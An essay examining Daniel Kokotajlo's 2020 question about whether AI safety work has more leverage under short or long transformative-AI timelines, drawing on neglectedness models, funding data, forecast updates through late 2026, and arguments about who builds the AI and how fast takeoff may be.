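# Kokotajlo on whether we have more influence over short or long AI timelines

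## The question Kokotajlo asked in 2020

AI timelines are estimates of how long it will be until transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI powerful enough to change civilisation dramatically. People who work on making that change go well disagree about the date, and most of them spread their probabilities over many years, which makes it hard to plan. A project that needs ten years to produce results achieves little if TAI arrives in five, while rushing to be ready in five years wastes opportunities if TAI is thirty years away. How much attention to give each date depends partly on how likely it is, but a person's work might also matter more in some of these futures than in others.

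Daniel Kokotajlo raised that possibility on 5 November 2020. He was a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies how advanced AI could lead to conflict and large-scale suffering, and he had earlier left a philosophy PhD to work at AI Impacts, a small organisation that researches AI forecasting. He posted his question on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, and on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement. On the second site he appears as kokotajlod (2020), and the post's title is *What considerations influence whether I have more influence over short or long timelines?*

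The post is two short paragraphs long. Kokotajlo wrote that his timelines had been shortening and that he, like many of his colleagues, was rethinking his priorities as a result. He gave no dates and no reason for the change. (OpenAI had released its language model GPT-3 about five months earlier, and commenters on the post mention it repeatedly.) He suspected that there were general considerations, besides the probabilities themselves, that should lead people to favor plans for short timelines or plans for long ones. His one example, which he did not develop, was that AI safety may be more neglected if timelines are short. Few other people will have worked on the problem before someone has to solve it, so each person's contribution would have a higher expected value. He and his colleagues were "very unsure" which considerations mattered most or how they balanced, so he was asking everyone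 else.

Kokotajlo indicated his own leaning in the LessWrong comments, in reply to a commenter who had set AI aside and discussed influence over short and long periods in general. The commenter offered two models. In the first, a chaotic system, a small push today can greatly change the distant future, but nobody can calculate which push leads to which outcome. Over a short period, the effect is easier to calculate but very small. In the second model, what we do now affects the distant future mostly through the resources it leaves us with, because resources are useful for almost any goal. So the further ahead one looks, the more sense it makes to build up general-purpose resources, and the commenter thought knowledge was a more important resource than money.

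Kokotajlo accepted much of this but thought it conflated two things. The commenter was comparing the near and distant effects of an action, while a short timeline is a claim about when the decisive events happen. If they happen in the next few years, an action whose effects reach only a few years ahead can still matter enormously. The commenter doubted that anyone could change much in so little time.

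Kokotajlo thought that long timelines call for acquiring resources, especially knowledge, and that short timelines call for a lot of that too, "but with a good deal more direct action". He was doing some of both, in proportion to how likely he thought each scenario was, but he was starting to think that short timelines deserved "a bit more" weight than their probability alone would suggest. He told the commenter that he would be very grateful to anyone who could convince him that the balance favoured long-timelines plans.

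### Probability times leverage

The question rests on expected-value reasoning. The value of aiming an effort at a particular timeline is that timeline's probability multiplied by the effort's leverage, which is how much good the effort would do if that timeline turned out to be correct.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone thinks there is a 30% chance that timelines are short and a 70% chance that they are long. Suppose also that a year of their work would do three units of good if timelines are short and one unit if they are long. Aiming at short timelines has an expected value of 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 and aiming at long timelines has an expected value of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, so aiming at short timelines is better even though they are less likely.

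How big does the advantage in leverage have to be? If p is the credence in short timelines, aiming at them is better whenever

leverage if short ÷ leverage if long > (1 − p) ÷ p.

If p is 30%, the threshold is 70/30, or about 2.3. Someone who thinks their work would matter twice as much if timelines are short should still aim at long ones, but they should switch if they think it would matter two and a half times as much. The threshold falls quickly as p rises, from 9 at 10% to 1 at 50%, where any advantage for short timelines is enough.

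In the comments, Kokotajlo gave an extreme example of the same logic. A black hole might be heading for Earth, but he felt justified in acting as if none were, because if one is, we are doomed whatever we do. Our leverage in that scenario is roughly zero, so even someone who thinks it fairly probable should give it no attention. The same reasoning can count against focusing on short timelines as easily as for it. If TAI were coming so soon that nobody could affect how it went, planners should ignore that possibility and work on the others.

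Taken literally, the rule means that all of the next hour's work should go wherever the product is larger, but Kokotajlo was splitting his time. The usual justification for splitting is diminishing returns. Each added unit of work in a scenario achieves less than the one before, so leverage there falls as effort increases. One crude way to split is to divide effort in proportion to the two products. In the example above, short timelines would get 0.9 out of a total of 1.6, or 56% of the effort, against 30% on credence alone. That is much more than "a bit more". If the leverage advantage were 1.5 instead of 3, the share would be 39%, which seems closer to what Kokotajlo had in mind.

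The arithmetic also assumes that work aimed at one scenario is useless in the other. Such work often helps in both, and the sum then has to include its value in each. A larger problem is that nobody has measured leverage. People estimate it by argument, mostly about neglectedness and tractability, which is how much an added unit of work improves the chance of success. Forecasters do at least publish and revise their credences, and Kokotajlo has been unusually open about his.

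### Kokotajlo's forecasts since 2020

In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a short document arguing for timelines of under ten years. His EA Forum profile (kokotajlod) links to it and includes undated comments that show how shorter timelines change a person's priorities. In one, advising someone on charitable giving, he put 50% on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the intellectual work people do, arriving within about four years. He concluded that research and development no longer had much time to make a difference, so the money should go to things that help people quickly, such as bed nets and cash transfers. In another, he suggested counting only the good that an intervention does in the next five years.

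He later worked at OpenAI, left in 2024, and now leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, describes in detail a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman in 2027. Kokotajlo and his coauthors considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians (the dates by which they thought arrival was 50% likely) were somewhat later. His median was 2027 when the writing began and 2028 by the time the scenario came out. Many readers nonetheless took the title as a prediction of the date.

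Then his forecast moved back. His March 2026 distribution for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks peaked in 2028, with a median of 2030 and an 80% range from 2027 to some point after 2050. The median is later than the peak because the distribution has a long right tail, in which any single year in the 2040s is unlikely but the many later years add up. So one of the best-known advocates of short timelines saw about a 10% chance of waiting more than 25 years. He gave 28% to arrival before the current US presidential term ends in January 2029, and 35% to arrival during the next term.

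Since then, every update has gone in the other direction. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when a leading AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. His median for top-expert AI moved about a year and a half earlier. The main reason was that AI systems were handling longer coding tasks sooner than the group had expected. Kokotajlo now estimated that the length of task they could handle was doubling every four months, down from his earlier estimate of five and a half.

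In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) tried a more direct method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They started from "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies, and assumed that the uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median guesses were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at the automated-coder point. The uplift minus one would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19. That takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated-coder point would come in the spring of 2028.

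The starting figure is uncertain. One experiment had measured an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, probably an underestimate because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an uplift of 4, but they may well have overstated how much the tools help. Still, Kokotajlo got nearly the same date from two other methods, and he became a little more confident. By then his median for top-expert AI was less than two and a half years away.

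A much bigger revision followed three months later. On 5 November 2026 the evaluation organisation METR, which had access to internal data at Anthropic, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised the evaluators, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR noted that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

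In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its safety policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The threshold is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as a plausible cause. She wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

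Kokotajlo's group revised its forecasts within days. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which Kokotajlo co-wrote, translated METR's figures into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, their model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November 2026. In August he had given a 50% chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029, meaning AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. All the authors now expected that milestone in 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

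Their methods did not all give the same date for the superhuman researcher. Extrapolating the speed-up reported by staff gave mid-2028, while the group's main model had a median of February 2027 after the group kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate.

Not everyone agreed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought the updates pointed in the right direction but put the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worried that some people had begun to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, made an objection that seems more damaging.

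METR's evidence is about the automation of AI research, but people with long timelines have usually thought the obstacle was getting from superhuman AI research to superhuman ability at everything else. That may depend on data from outside AI research that is slow to collect. He also suspected that extra computing power for experiments explains part of Anthropic's acceleration.

The November numbers change how much leverage short timelines need under the rule. Kokotajlo's March forecast gave a 28% chance of arrival by January 2029, so short timelines needed about 2.6 times the leverage of long ones to outweigh them. If "short" now means before 2028 and its probability is 35%, they need about 1.9 times the leverage. At 65%, they need only a little more than half.

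The group's forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, but a slowdown is one of the main things that people worried about short timelines are trying to bring about. Anyone who thinks one might happen should have a lower credence in short timelines than these figures suggest. Leverage also changes as the date gets closer. When Kokotajlo discussed short timelines in the 2020 comments, he had in mind something like the next seven years. An estimate of how much a person could achieve in seven years is little help in judging how much they could achieve in one.

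*Correction to the text above: the sentence introducing Tadepalli should end "made the more damaging objection."*

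## How much work each scenario will receive

Responding to Kokotajlo's point about neglectedness, a LessWrong user proposed that short and very long timelines are the most neglected. On timelines in between, AI will be a bigger deal and the safety field will have had time to gain researchers and produce results. If TAI takes very long, there will have been an AI winter, a period when progress stalls and interest fades, and people may have dismissed the safety field as doomsayers.

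Short timelines will almost certainly receive less work, because an early deadline leaves fewer years to do it. The claim that safety would be neglected on very long timelines is weaker. An AI winter would slow the field, but it wouldn't erase the research already done. Safety could end up as neglected as before only if that research stopped being useful, for example because the AI of 2060 ran on entirely different principles. That is plausible, but someone who believes it has little reason to do safety research now, because their own work would become obsolete too.

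### What builds up in the meantime

People who care about AI safety will probably have more money the later TAI arrives, because savings grow, salaries rise and communities get bigger. One respondent in the thread considered this only a weak reason to favour long timelines, because they didn't think a lack of money was holding the field back. They considered knowledge a more serious reason, since we will know more about making TAI go well the longer we wait, but thought there was "something fishy" about this argument. We already know a fair amount about what TAI will be like if it is close, but much less if it is far off, so in the second case we would have to wait a good while just to catch up. The respondent guessed that the two effects roughly cancel.

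In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord called the underlying problem nearsightedness. The further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safe might later find that another part of the problem mattered more, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done at the time had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

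Some kinds of work are much less affected by this. Recruiting people, improving one's skills and steering the field in a better direction stay useful for longer, and the benefits of some of them compound. Ord guessed that an hour spent building a movement early on could yield a hundred hours of labour later. When he wrote, a survey of experts gave a median date of 2040 for roughly human-level AI. He advised putting more of the next decade into these kinds of work and leaving most of the research on specific risks until afterwards. He made an exception for research that has to be done in successive stages, but he was unsure how early it needs to start.

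So if TAI is far off, nearsightedness is a reason to build up people and money now, much as Kokotajlo suggested. But those resources have to survive until TAI arrives. In *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities*, Kokotajlo (2020) had brainstormed ways the world might change before then, and the worst of them came up in the thread: a world war, a breakdown in society's ability to reason collectively, or some catastrophe nobody has thought of. Each year of waiting carries some risk of this kind. The risk works like a discount rate, the percentage economists take off a benefit for each year it is delayed, and it favours short timelines.

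The commenter debating Kokotajlo replied that the discount rate has to be weighed against the rate of return on investment. If each year carries a 2% chance of a disaster that makes all earlier preparation worthless, the chance of getting through twenty years without one is about 67%. Resources growing at 10% a year would multiply by 6.7 over the same period. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) puts 10% at the low end of the effective altruism community's past growth, and adds that others will also be doing more by then. The return easily beats the discount rate if we care only about the average amount of resources left, but spending on safety has diminishing returns.

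In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) combine these effects in one model. A single funder holds all the money for AI safety, earns a return on what it saves, and chooses how much to spend each year on research and on influence over AI development. The chance that AGI goes well follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. The standard settings are a 2% discount rate and capital growth that slows from 20% to 8.5% a year over a decade.

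In most cases, the best plan was to spend far more each year than the community's 3% or less. The best rate was about 35% a year if the median date for AGI was 2030 and safety was hard, but closer to 5% if the median was 2050. A higher discount rate made it better to spend earlier. Starting with ten times as much money only about doubled the chance of success.

The paper came out on 24 October 2022 and named the FTX Foundation as one of the important funders. Eighteen days later, FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind the foundation, went bankrupt, and the foundation lost the money it had planned to give away.

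### Why an even split favours the late case

The early case would get less work than the late one even if the field never grew. A writer on the EA Forum showed this in 2023 with a hypothetical group of 500 people, the only ones working on AI safety. They think TAI is equally likely to arrive in 2033 and in 2043, so it seems fair for half of them to prepare for each date. By 2033, each case has received 2,500 person-years of work. If TAI hasn't arrived, all 500 people turn to 2043 and add another 5,000 person-years, which brings the late case to 7,500, three times as much as the equally likely early case. Both cases can get 5,000 only if everyone works on the early one until 2033.

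Equal totals are the best target if each doubling of effort adds the same amount to the chance of success. On that assumption, the group should divide its work over the full twenty years in proportion to the odds. If it gives the early date only a 30% chance, that scenario should receive 3,000 of the 10,000 person-years. All of that work has to be done in the first decade, when only 5,000 person-years are available, so the group should spend 60% of its time until 2033 on a scenario it thinks is 30% likely.

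The example leaves out a lot. The group would probably grow, so even more people would work on the late case. But some projects need more than ten years, and a group that ignored the late case until 2033 would start them too late.

### Cotton-Barratt's two models

The most careful attempt to quantify neglectedness, Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), predates Kokotajlo's post. It compared safety work for roughly human-level AI arriving "soon", within twenty years (by 2035), with safety work for AI arriving "later", in twenty to seventy years.

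He started from the fact that nobody knows how much work it will take to make AI safe. It might take a hundred researcher-years or a hundred thousand. If every order of magnitude in that range is equally likely, going from 100 researcher-years to 1,000 has the same chance of solving the problem as going from 1,000 to 10,000, which takes ten times as much work. The chance of success therefore rises with the logarithm of total work. The slope of ln x is 1/x, so the value of an extra unit of work is proportional to 1/x, where x is the total work everyone will have done by the deadline.

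The value of a unit aimed at "soon", divided by the value of a unit aimed at "later", is then

probability ratio × nearsightedness ratio × (total work if later ÷ total work if soon).

The nearsightedness ratio compares how relevant today's work will be in each scenario. For the numbers, Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre where he worked.

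| Ratio | Number of estimates | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon ÷ later | 8 | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work, soon ÷ later | 5 | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
| Total work by the deadline, later ÷ soon | 5 | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |
| Work already done by 2015, later ÷ soon | 5 | 3 | 1 to 10 |

The medians give 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so a unit of work aimed at "soon" was worth about three times as much, even though "soon" was less than a quarter as likely.

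This direct-work model assumes that what someone does today has no effect on how much others do later. Cotton-Barratt also modelled the opposite extreme, in which work attracts more work. Suppose the total work done on a problem is h today and grows exponentially until the deadline. Adding 1% to h today then makes the total 1% bigger at every later date. Because success depends on the logarithm of the total, that 1% is worth the same however large the total is, so the date of the deadline doesn't matter. The only thing that matters is how easy it is to add 1% now, which is proportional to 1/h. The researchers' median was that "later" had already received three times as much work as "soon", which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so a unit of work aimed at "later" was worth about one and a half times as much as one aimed at "soon".

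The models differ in what happens to a contribution after someone makes it. In the direct-work model, it stays the same size while the field grows, so if AI comes late it is a small part of a very large total. In the growth model, it grows along with the field. The direct-work model better fits a technical result that nobody builds on, and the growth model better fits recruiting a researcher who goes on to recruit others. Cotton-Barratt built the models to err in different directions and expected the truth to lie in between. He thought it was unrealistic to assume, in a way that favours "later", that the field would grow exponentially right up to the deadline.

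The result also depends heavily on whose guesses are used. Multiplying the lowest figures in the direct-work model gives 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153. Only the probability estimates followed a discussion. Cotton-Barratt warned that swapping one person's numbers for another's could reverse the conclusion. He thought the models weakly supported putting more work into the "soon" scenario.

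His medians are easier to use today if the probabilities are removed. They then give "soon" 15 times the leverage of the alternative in the direct-work model and 3 times in the growth model. Multiplying probability by leverage favors "soon" if its probability is above about 6% in the direct-work model or 25% in the growth model. The median estimate in 2015 was around 18%, between those thresholds, so the models favored different scenarios. Many people would now put the chance of human-level AI by 2035 well above 25%, in which case both models favor "soon".

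### The penalty for delay

In September 2022 an academic at Cambridge posted an update on whether people worried about AI should work in universities or companies. The academic argued, among other things, that people shouldn't simply focus on the timelines that seem most likely. We may be "just screwed" if timelines are short, while somewhat longer timelines may be more tractable. Short timelines might also be less neglected than they looked, because so many people were already focusing on them.

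A commenter thought neglectedness instead favored work on short timelines. If the field kept growing at its current pace, there might be almost 1,000 times as much total effort in a world with TAI in twenty years as in a world with TAI in five. Overall, the commenter guessed that work should be discounted by perhaps 10x for each decade its benefits are delayed. Neglectedness alone would make the discount 20x, but the commenter thought longer timelines were about twice as tractable. Someone else suggested 3–5x per decade, adding that 10x "doesn't seem crazy".

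These guesses rest on a growth rate, which can be roughly checked. A thousandfold difference over fifteen years would require total work to grow by 58% a year. An EA Forum count in 2025 found about 600 people working on technical AI safety and 500 on policy and other non-technical work. Its author had estimated 400 in total in 2022, so the field had grown by about 40% a year. The number of technical staff had grown by 21% a year since 2010.

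If total work grows by 21% a year, it multiplies by 6.7 in a decade. Halving that for tractability, as the commenter did, leaves a penalty of about 3.4x. At 40% a year, the penalty is about 14x. The real growth figures give a range that roughly covers both commenters' guesses, and the thousandfold figure looks too high. The headcount is rough because it covers people at organisations that the author could identify as working on safety, so it misses many academics and may include people at broader institutes who mostly work on other things.

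The objection that short timelines are hopeless works only if a unit of effort achieves more when a lot of other effort is already in place, which is the reverse of diminishing returns. This can happen. If a bridge needs a hundred planks and has only ten, an eleventh achieves nothing. But unlike with the bridge, nobody knows how much effort AI safety needs. The commenter argued that returns diminish unless we know almost exactly which order of magnitude of effort is enough, or the chance of success is far below 1%.

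If the logarithm of the work required follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the chance of success with x units of work is Φ(z), where z = (ln x − μ) ÷ σ and Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. Each extra unit of work then adds more to the chance of success than the last only while z is below −σ, which means while the chance of success is below Φ(−σ). That cut-off is about 1% for someone whose uncertainty is a factor of ten in either direction (σ ≈ 2.3), and about 24% for someone whose uncertainty is a factor of two (σ ≈ 0.7).

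Cook and Corlouer's S-shaped curve also allows for increasing returns. They looked at whether a funder who expects AGI soon should save money in case it comes late. Saving was only occasionally worthwhile, and required a low chance of success that would rise steeply with a few more decades of preparation, a low discount rate, and influence that either stayed affordable or wasn't very important. So someone who thinks we have a 10% chance of success on short timelines can't dismiss short timelines as hopeless unless they also claim to know quite precisely how hard the problem is.

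### Whether short timelines are still neglected

The suggestion that short timelines were already crowded has held up better. Ord returned to the subject in 2026 in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* and recommended that governments, academics and civil society do more to prepare for TAI arriving early. But he thought the people already working on AI risk were hedging strongly against early arrival, and might even be betting on it. He wasn't sure, because it is hard to see everything the community is doing.

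Funding for AI safety has clearly grown. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated on 1 November, lists thirteen funders who gave a total of about $570 million in 2025 and are expected to give $1.85 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving, the largest, goes from $409 million to $1 billion, and the OpenAI Foundation goes from nothing to $250 million. Many of these figures are best guesses, some money is counted twice because one funder passes it to another, and Coefficient's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general. But these errors would have to be very large to account for the growth.

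Much more funding may follow. TNW reported an estimate that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees hold roughly $370 billion in philanthropic assets, though this is for all causes and depends on the AI companies' valuations.

Money only helps with an early deadline if somebody can turn it into useful work in time. By one estimate from spring 2026, only 30 to 60 people in the world were making grants in AI safety, and promising projects went unfunded because nobody had time to assess them. Training fellowships expected to train 2,000 to 2,500 technical researchers in 2026, but organisations were short of experienced people to supervise them. Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that the safety-focused staff at the AI companies might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Most of these shortages will ease with time, so the new money will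 probably do more for a world where TAI arrives in the mid-2030s than for one where it arrives in 2027. Kokotajlo was right that money wasn't the bottleneck, and the rapid growth in funding since his thread makes the early scenario relatively more neglected.

Even if everyone in the field were preparing for TAI at the end of 2027, that scenario would receive only the work done by then. Another nine years of growth at 21% a year would multiply the total by 5.6. In Cotton-Barratt's direct-work model, if today's work is equally relevant to both dates, anyone who gave the 2027 scenario more than about a 15% chance should prioritize it. In his growth model, the extra years make no difference, and if many people were already working on short timelines, that would be a reason not to join them.

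Short timelines are also more crowded for some types of work than for others. A commenter on Ord's essay thought there was too much research on solving alignment and too little effort to delay TAI, which would matter most if TAI were close. The commenter also complained that people studying the other problems TAI will raise rarely ask how to solve them on short timelines.

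## Who builds the AI, and whether anyone can change the outcome

Whether AI safety work can change the outcome depends largely on whether the people building TAI will listen, and Kokotajlo thought this also favored short timelines. If TAI came soon, he and others concerned about safety had a good idea of which projects would build it. Some of them already worked on those projects, which seemed at least somewhat concerned about safety themselves. If TAI came much later, a less sympathetic company or a national government might build it, and the same people would have much less influence.

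### The likely builders

Kokotajlo gave off-the-cuff odds on who would build TAI if it arrived within seven years, by November 2027. He put 40% on OpenAI, 20% on DeepMind (Google's AI lab) and 40% on everyone else. He thought other companies had the money but had less talent and weren't acting as if short timelines were possible.

Another commenter doubted that anyone could narrow the field down so far. Social media companies and trading firms profit from modelling the world accurately, and some of them have good reason to keep their research secret. The commenter argued that a good enough model of the world would be able to plan, so a company could build AGI without trying to, and asked how outsiders could know that GPT-3 was closer to AGI than the system that picks posts for Facebook's feed.

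Kokotajlo thought the feed system was probably smaller than GPT-3, because it has to run so often, and he tried to work out what a bigger one would cost. If two billion people each see 500 posts a day, Facebook has to choose a trillion posts. GPT-3 cost about 6 cents per thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). If choosing a post cost as much as producing one token, the daily bill would be

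1,000,000,000,000 × $0.00006 = $60 million.

Facebook's advertising revenue in 2019 was about $191 million a day, so it could have afforded to run a model as expensive as GPT-3, but not one ten times as expensive. The commenter admitted to being overconfident about what Facebook could spend, and Kokotajlo accepted that the feed system might be as big as GPT-3, though he still thought it was probably smaller. He also conceded that he lacked the expertise to judge who was ahead and was mostly repeating what he had heard.

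What he had heard was broadly right. In late 2026 the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and all of them descend from language models like GPT-3. No feed-ranking or trading system has become a rival. The closest case is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund, but it too became a leading AI developer by building language models.

Anthropic did not exist when Kokotajlo gave his odds. Less than eight weeks later, Kokotajlo (2020), in *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, shared OpenAI's announcement that Amodei and several co-founders were leaving to start a new project, and asked whether anyone knew what it was. The project became Anthropic, so his forecast did not name one of the leading companies and covered it only under "everyone else". But the access argument required only that safety researchers already know the builders, and Anthropic's founders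 came from the company he had considered most likely to build TAI. The odds can't be scored yet, because they apply only if TAI arrives by November 2027.

### From access to influence

Someone can know the people who build AI and still be unable to change what they do. The LessWrong commenter who debated Kokotajlo pointed out that a technology is very hard to stop if building it is profitable and the technical knowledge is public. Even a sympathetic company would struggle to stop it, because competitors can go ahead if that company holds back.

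Kokotajlo experienced the limits of inside access at OpenAI, where he worked in the governance division from 2022 to 2024. According to his LessWrong profile, he quit because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. He also refused to sign an agreement not to disparage OpenAI, according to the Wikipedia article *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*. The refusal could have cost him about $2 million in equity, though he kept it in the end. Later in 2024, Fortune reported his estimate that about half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left.

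Concerned people did work at the company most likely to build the AI, as Kokotajlo had said, but many of them left. Many others still work across the industry. By 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement, including 533 people at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI and 191 at Google. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed it. Someone with a good idea about safety can probably get it in front of such people. It is much less clear whether they can act on it while their companies are racing each other. Three months after that count, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed.

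In 2020 the LessWrong commenter told Kokotajlo that his influence was negligible in both Asia and the West unless he had a large following. He has since gained one. *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, a podcast episode, reports that over a million people read his scenario in its first few weeks, including US Vice President JD Vance. He has also moved into policy with a newer proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Lawfare's *Latest in Podcasts and Multimedia* describes as a policy pathway to delaying superintelligence.

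This history partly contradicts his argument. He expected his influence to shrink as timelines lengthened, but it grew enormously over the four and a half years after his post. If TAI had arrived in 2023, he would have gained almost none of that influence in time to use it. People at the start of their careers are in a similar position. Another respondent in the thread expected to have little influence if TAI came within four years, so they planned mainly for TAI arriving in four to twenty-five years. A senior researcher at one of the leading companies might reasonably plan mainly for TAI within four years instead.

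The time available to change the outcome may also be shorter than the time until TAI. Kokotajlo had argued in another post that people could lose control of the future before any AI takeover, perhaps gradually over several years. An outsider who needs two years to get a job at a leading company might then arrive too late even if TAI is three years away.

It is also easier to know what to offer the builders if TAI is close, because we can foresee the near future better than the distant future (nearsightedness). *Timelines to what?* describes a master's degree as a more flexible investment than research aimed at later dates, because the degree remains useful if TAI hasn't arrived by 2029.

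### Asia, governments and large companies

Kokotajlo had a broader reason to expect the influence of his community, the self-described rationalists around LessWrong, to fade. He thought that the longer TAI took, the more likely it was that someone in Asia would build it. Even in the West, he thought, power would pass from OpenAI and DeepMind to the tech giants and to government projects advised by prestigious academics. He considered these the usual centres of power and the situation in 2020 an anomaly.

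His critic replied that a country's total influence is a poor guide to any one person's. Someone's income barely tracks their country's GDP unless they are extremely rich, and Kokotajlo's influence could likewise rise while America's fell. The community was also a small part of American AI research, so it could grow or shrink independently.

Kokotajlo saw influence differently. He produces ideas, and he thought an idea matters if it passes through a chain of people to someone who is building AI or deciding whether to deploy it. His chains in the US were short; for example, a former boss of his lived in the same house as a top OpenAI researcher. His chains in China were long and weak, and his ideas were in English. He concluded that he was "orders of magnitude" more likely to have a positive effect in the US, though he expected this advantage to diminish over time.

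Arguments about networks are hard to test, but Kokotajlo's seems to fit his own case better than his critic's does. His later audience was largely American and extended to the US government rather than China's. But his critic was right that one person's influence can change far more quickly than a country's.

They also disagreed about what limits progress in AI. The critic thought that better algorithms mattered at least as much as raw resources, and that giant companies and governments are bad at finding them because they negotiate at length over one plan and then carry it out, while innovation requires letting many people try clever ideas. The critic believed that China produced breakthroughs much less often than America despite having four times the population. The critic also considered technical problems far easier to solve than social ones, and expected to have the most influence by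 finding a new insight before anyone else.

Kokotajlo answered that building AI would become more like building a bigger airport or dam than like inventing something. He expected resources to be the constraint rather than ideas, and algorithms invented in the US to reach China in less than a year on average. When the critic asked why, Kokotajlo continued the conversation in private.

Events since then support parts of both views. The leading companies are still American, as the critic expected, but the best openly released models are Chinese and only months behind. Part of the reason is distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026), Reuters quoted a US official who called distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, while people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Theft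 could close the gap faster. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo called it "quite plausible" that China would steal a leading American model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

Ideas still matter, but AI now supplies more of them. METR attributed most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, which weakens the critic's plan to get ahead through human insight.

One estimate in Forethought's research note gives the US a 95% chance of beating China to AGI if AI research is fully automated by 2027, 80% if that happens by 2035 and 50% if it happens by 2045. Someone with no influence in China and the same influence over American projects at every date would then have 95/80, or about 1.2, times as much leverage in the 2027 scenario as in the 2035 one, and 1.9 times as much as in the 2045 one. This advantage is small compared with the effect of neglectedness, where nine years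 of growth in the field gave a factor of 5.6.

The advantage would be larger if influence within the US also declined. Forethought expects it would, because other companies might overtake today's leaders and a government project would probably be harder to influence, even after years of building political connections. Governments have become more involved but haven't taken over. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) announced new safeguards and tighter limits on access to the companies' findings, but no pause. For now, the companies still make the decisions, as Kokotajlo's argument assumes they would under short timelines. His prediction about the long run will take much longer to test.

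### Current methods

One respondent in the thread gave a reason, which they called weak, to think short timelines are less tractable than long ones. If TAI comes soon, its builders will probably use "prosaic" methods, meaning scaled-up versions of existing machine learning, which are hard to make safe. With more time, researchers might develop more transparent designs. But they would also have far more computing power, and might use it to evolve an AI by brute force without understanding it.

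The thread's argument looks even weaker now. Forethought suggests that the current approach to AI may be unusually safe, because today's models learn from human text and gain a good understanding of human values before their developers train them to act on those values. An AI that learned from scratch by winning strategy games wouldn't start with that understanding. If transformative AI comes soon, it will probably come from the current approach, while if it comes later, it might come from a less safe one. But an AI can understand human values without acting on them, so this is a reason to doubt the thread's argument, but not to be confident in the opposite one.

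### Takeoff and warning shots

Kokotajlo's other reason for favouring short timelines was that he expected a faster takeoff the longer TAI took to arrive. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. A later arrival would mean more hardware overhang, which is computing power already in place that AI could use as soon as someone found the right algorithm. A sudden insight would also be more likely to trigger takeoff. A fast takeoff leaves less room for warning shots, incidents that alarm people while there is still time to respond, and he considered those "our best hope".

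Forethought argues the reverse, that longer timelines make a slow takeoff more likely. AI can speed up its own development by improving software, improving chip designs or expanding chip production. Software is the quickest to improve and will probably be automated first, so an early takeoff is likely to be fast and driven mainly by software. A simpler reason is that if each improvement in AI is difficult and expensive, TAI will take longer to arrive and will also improve more slowly afterwards.

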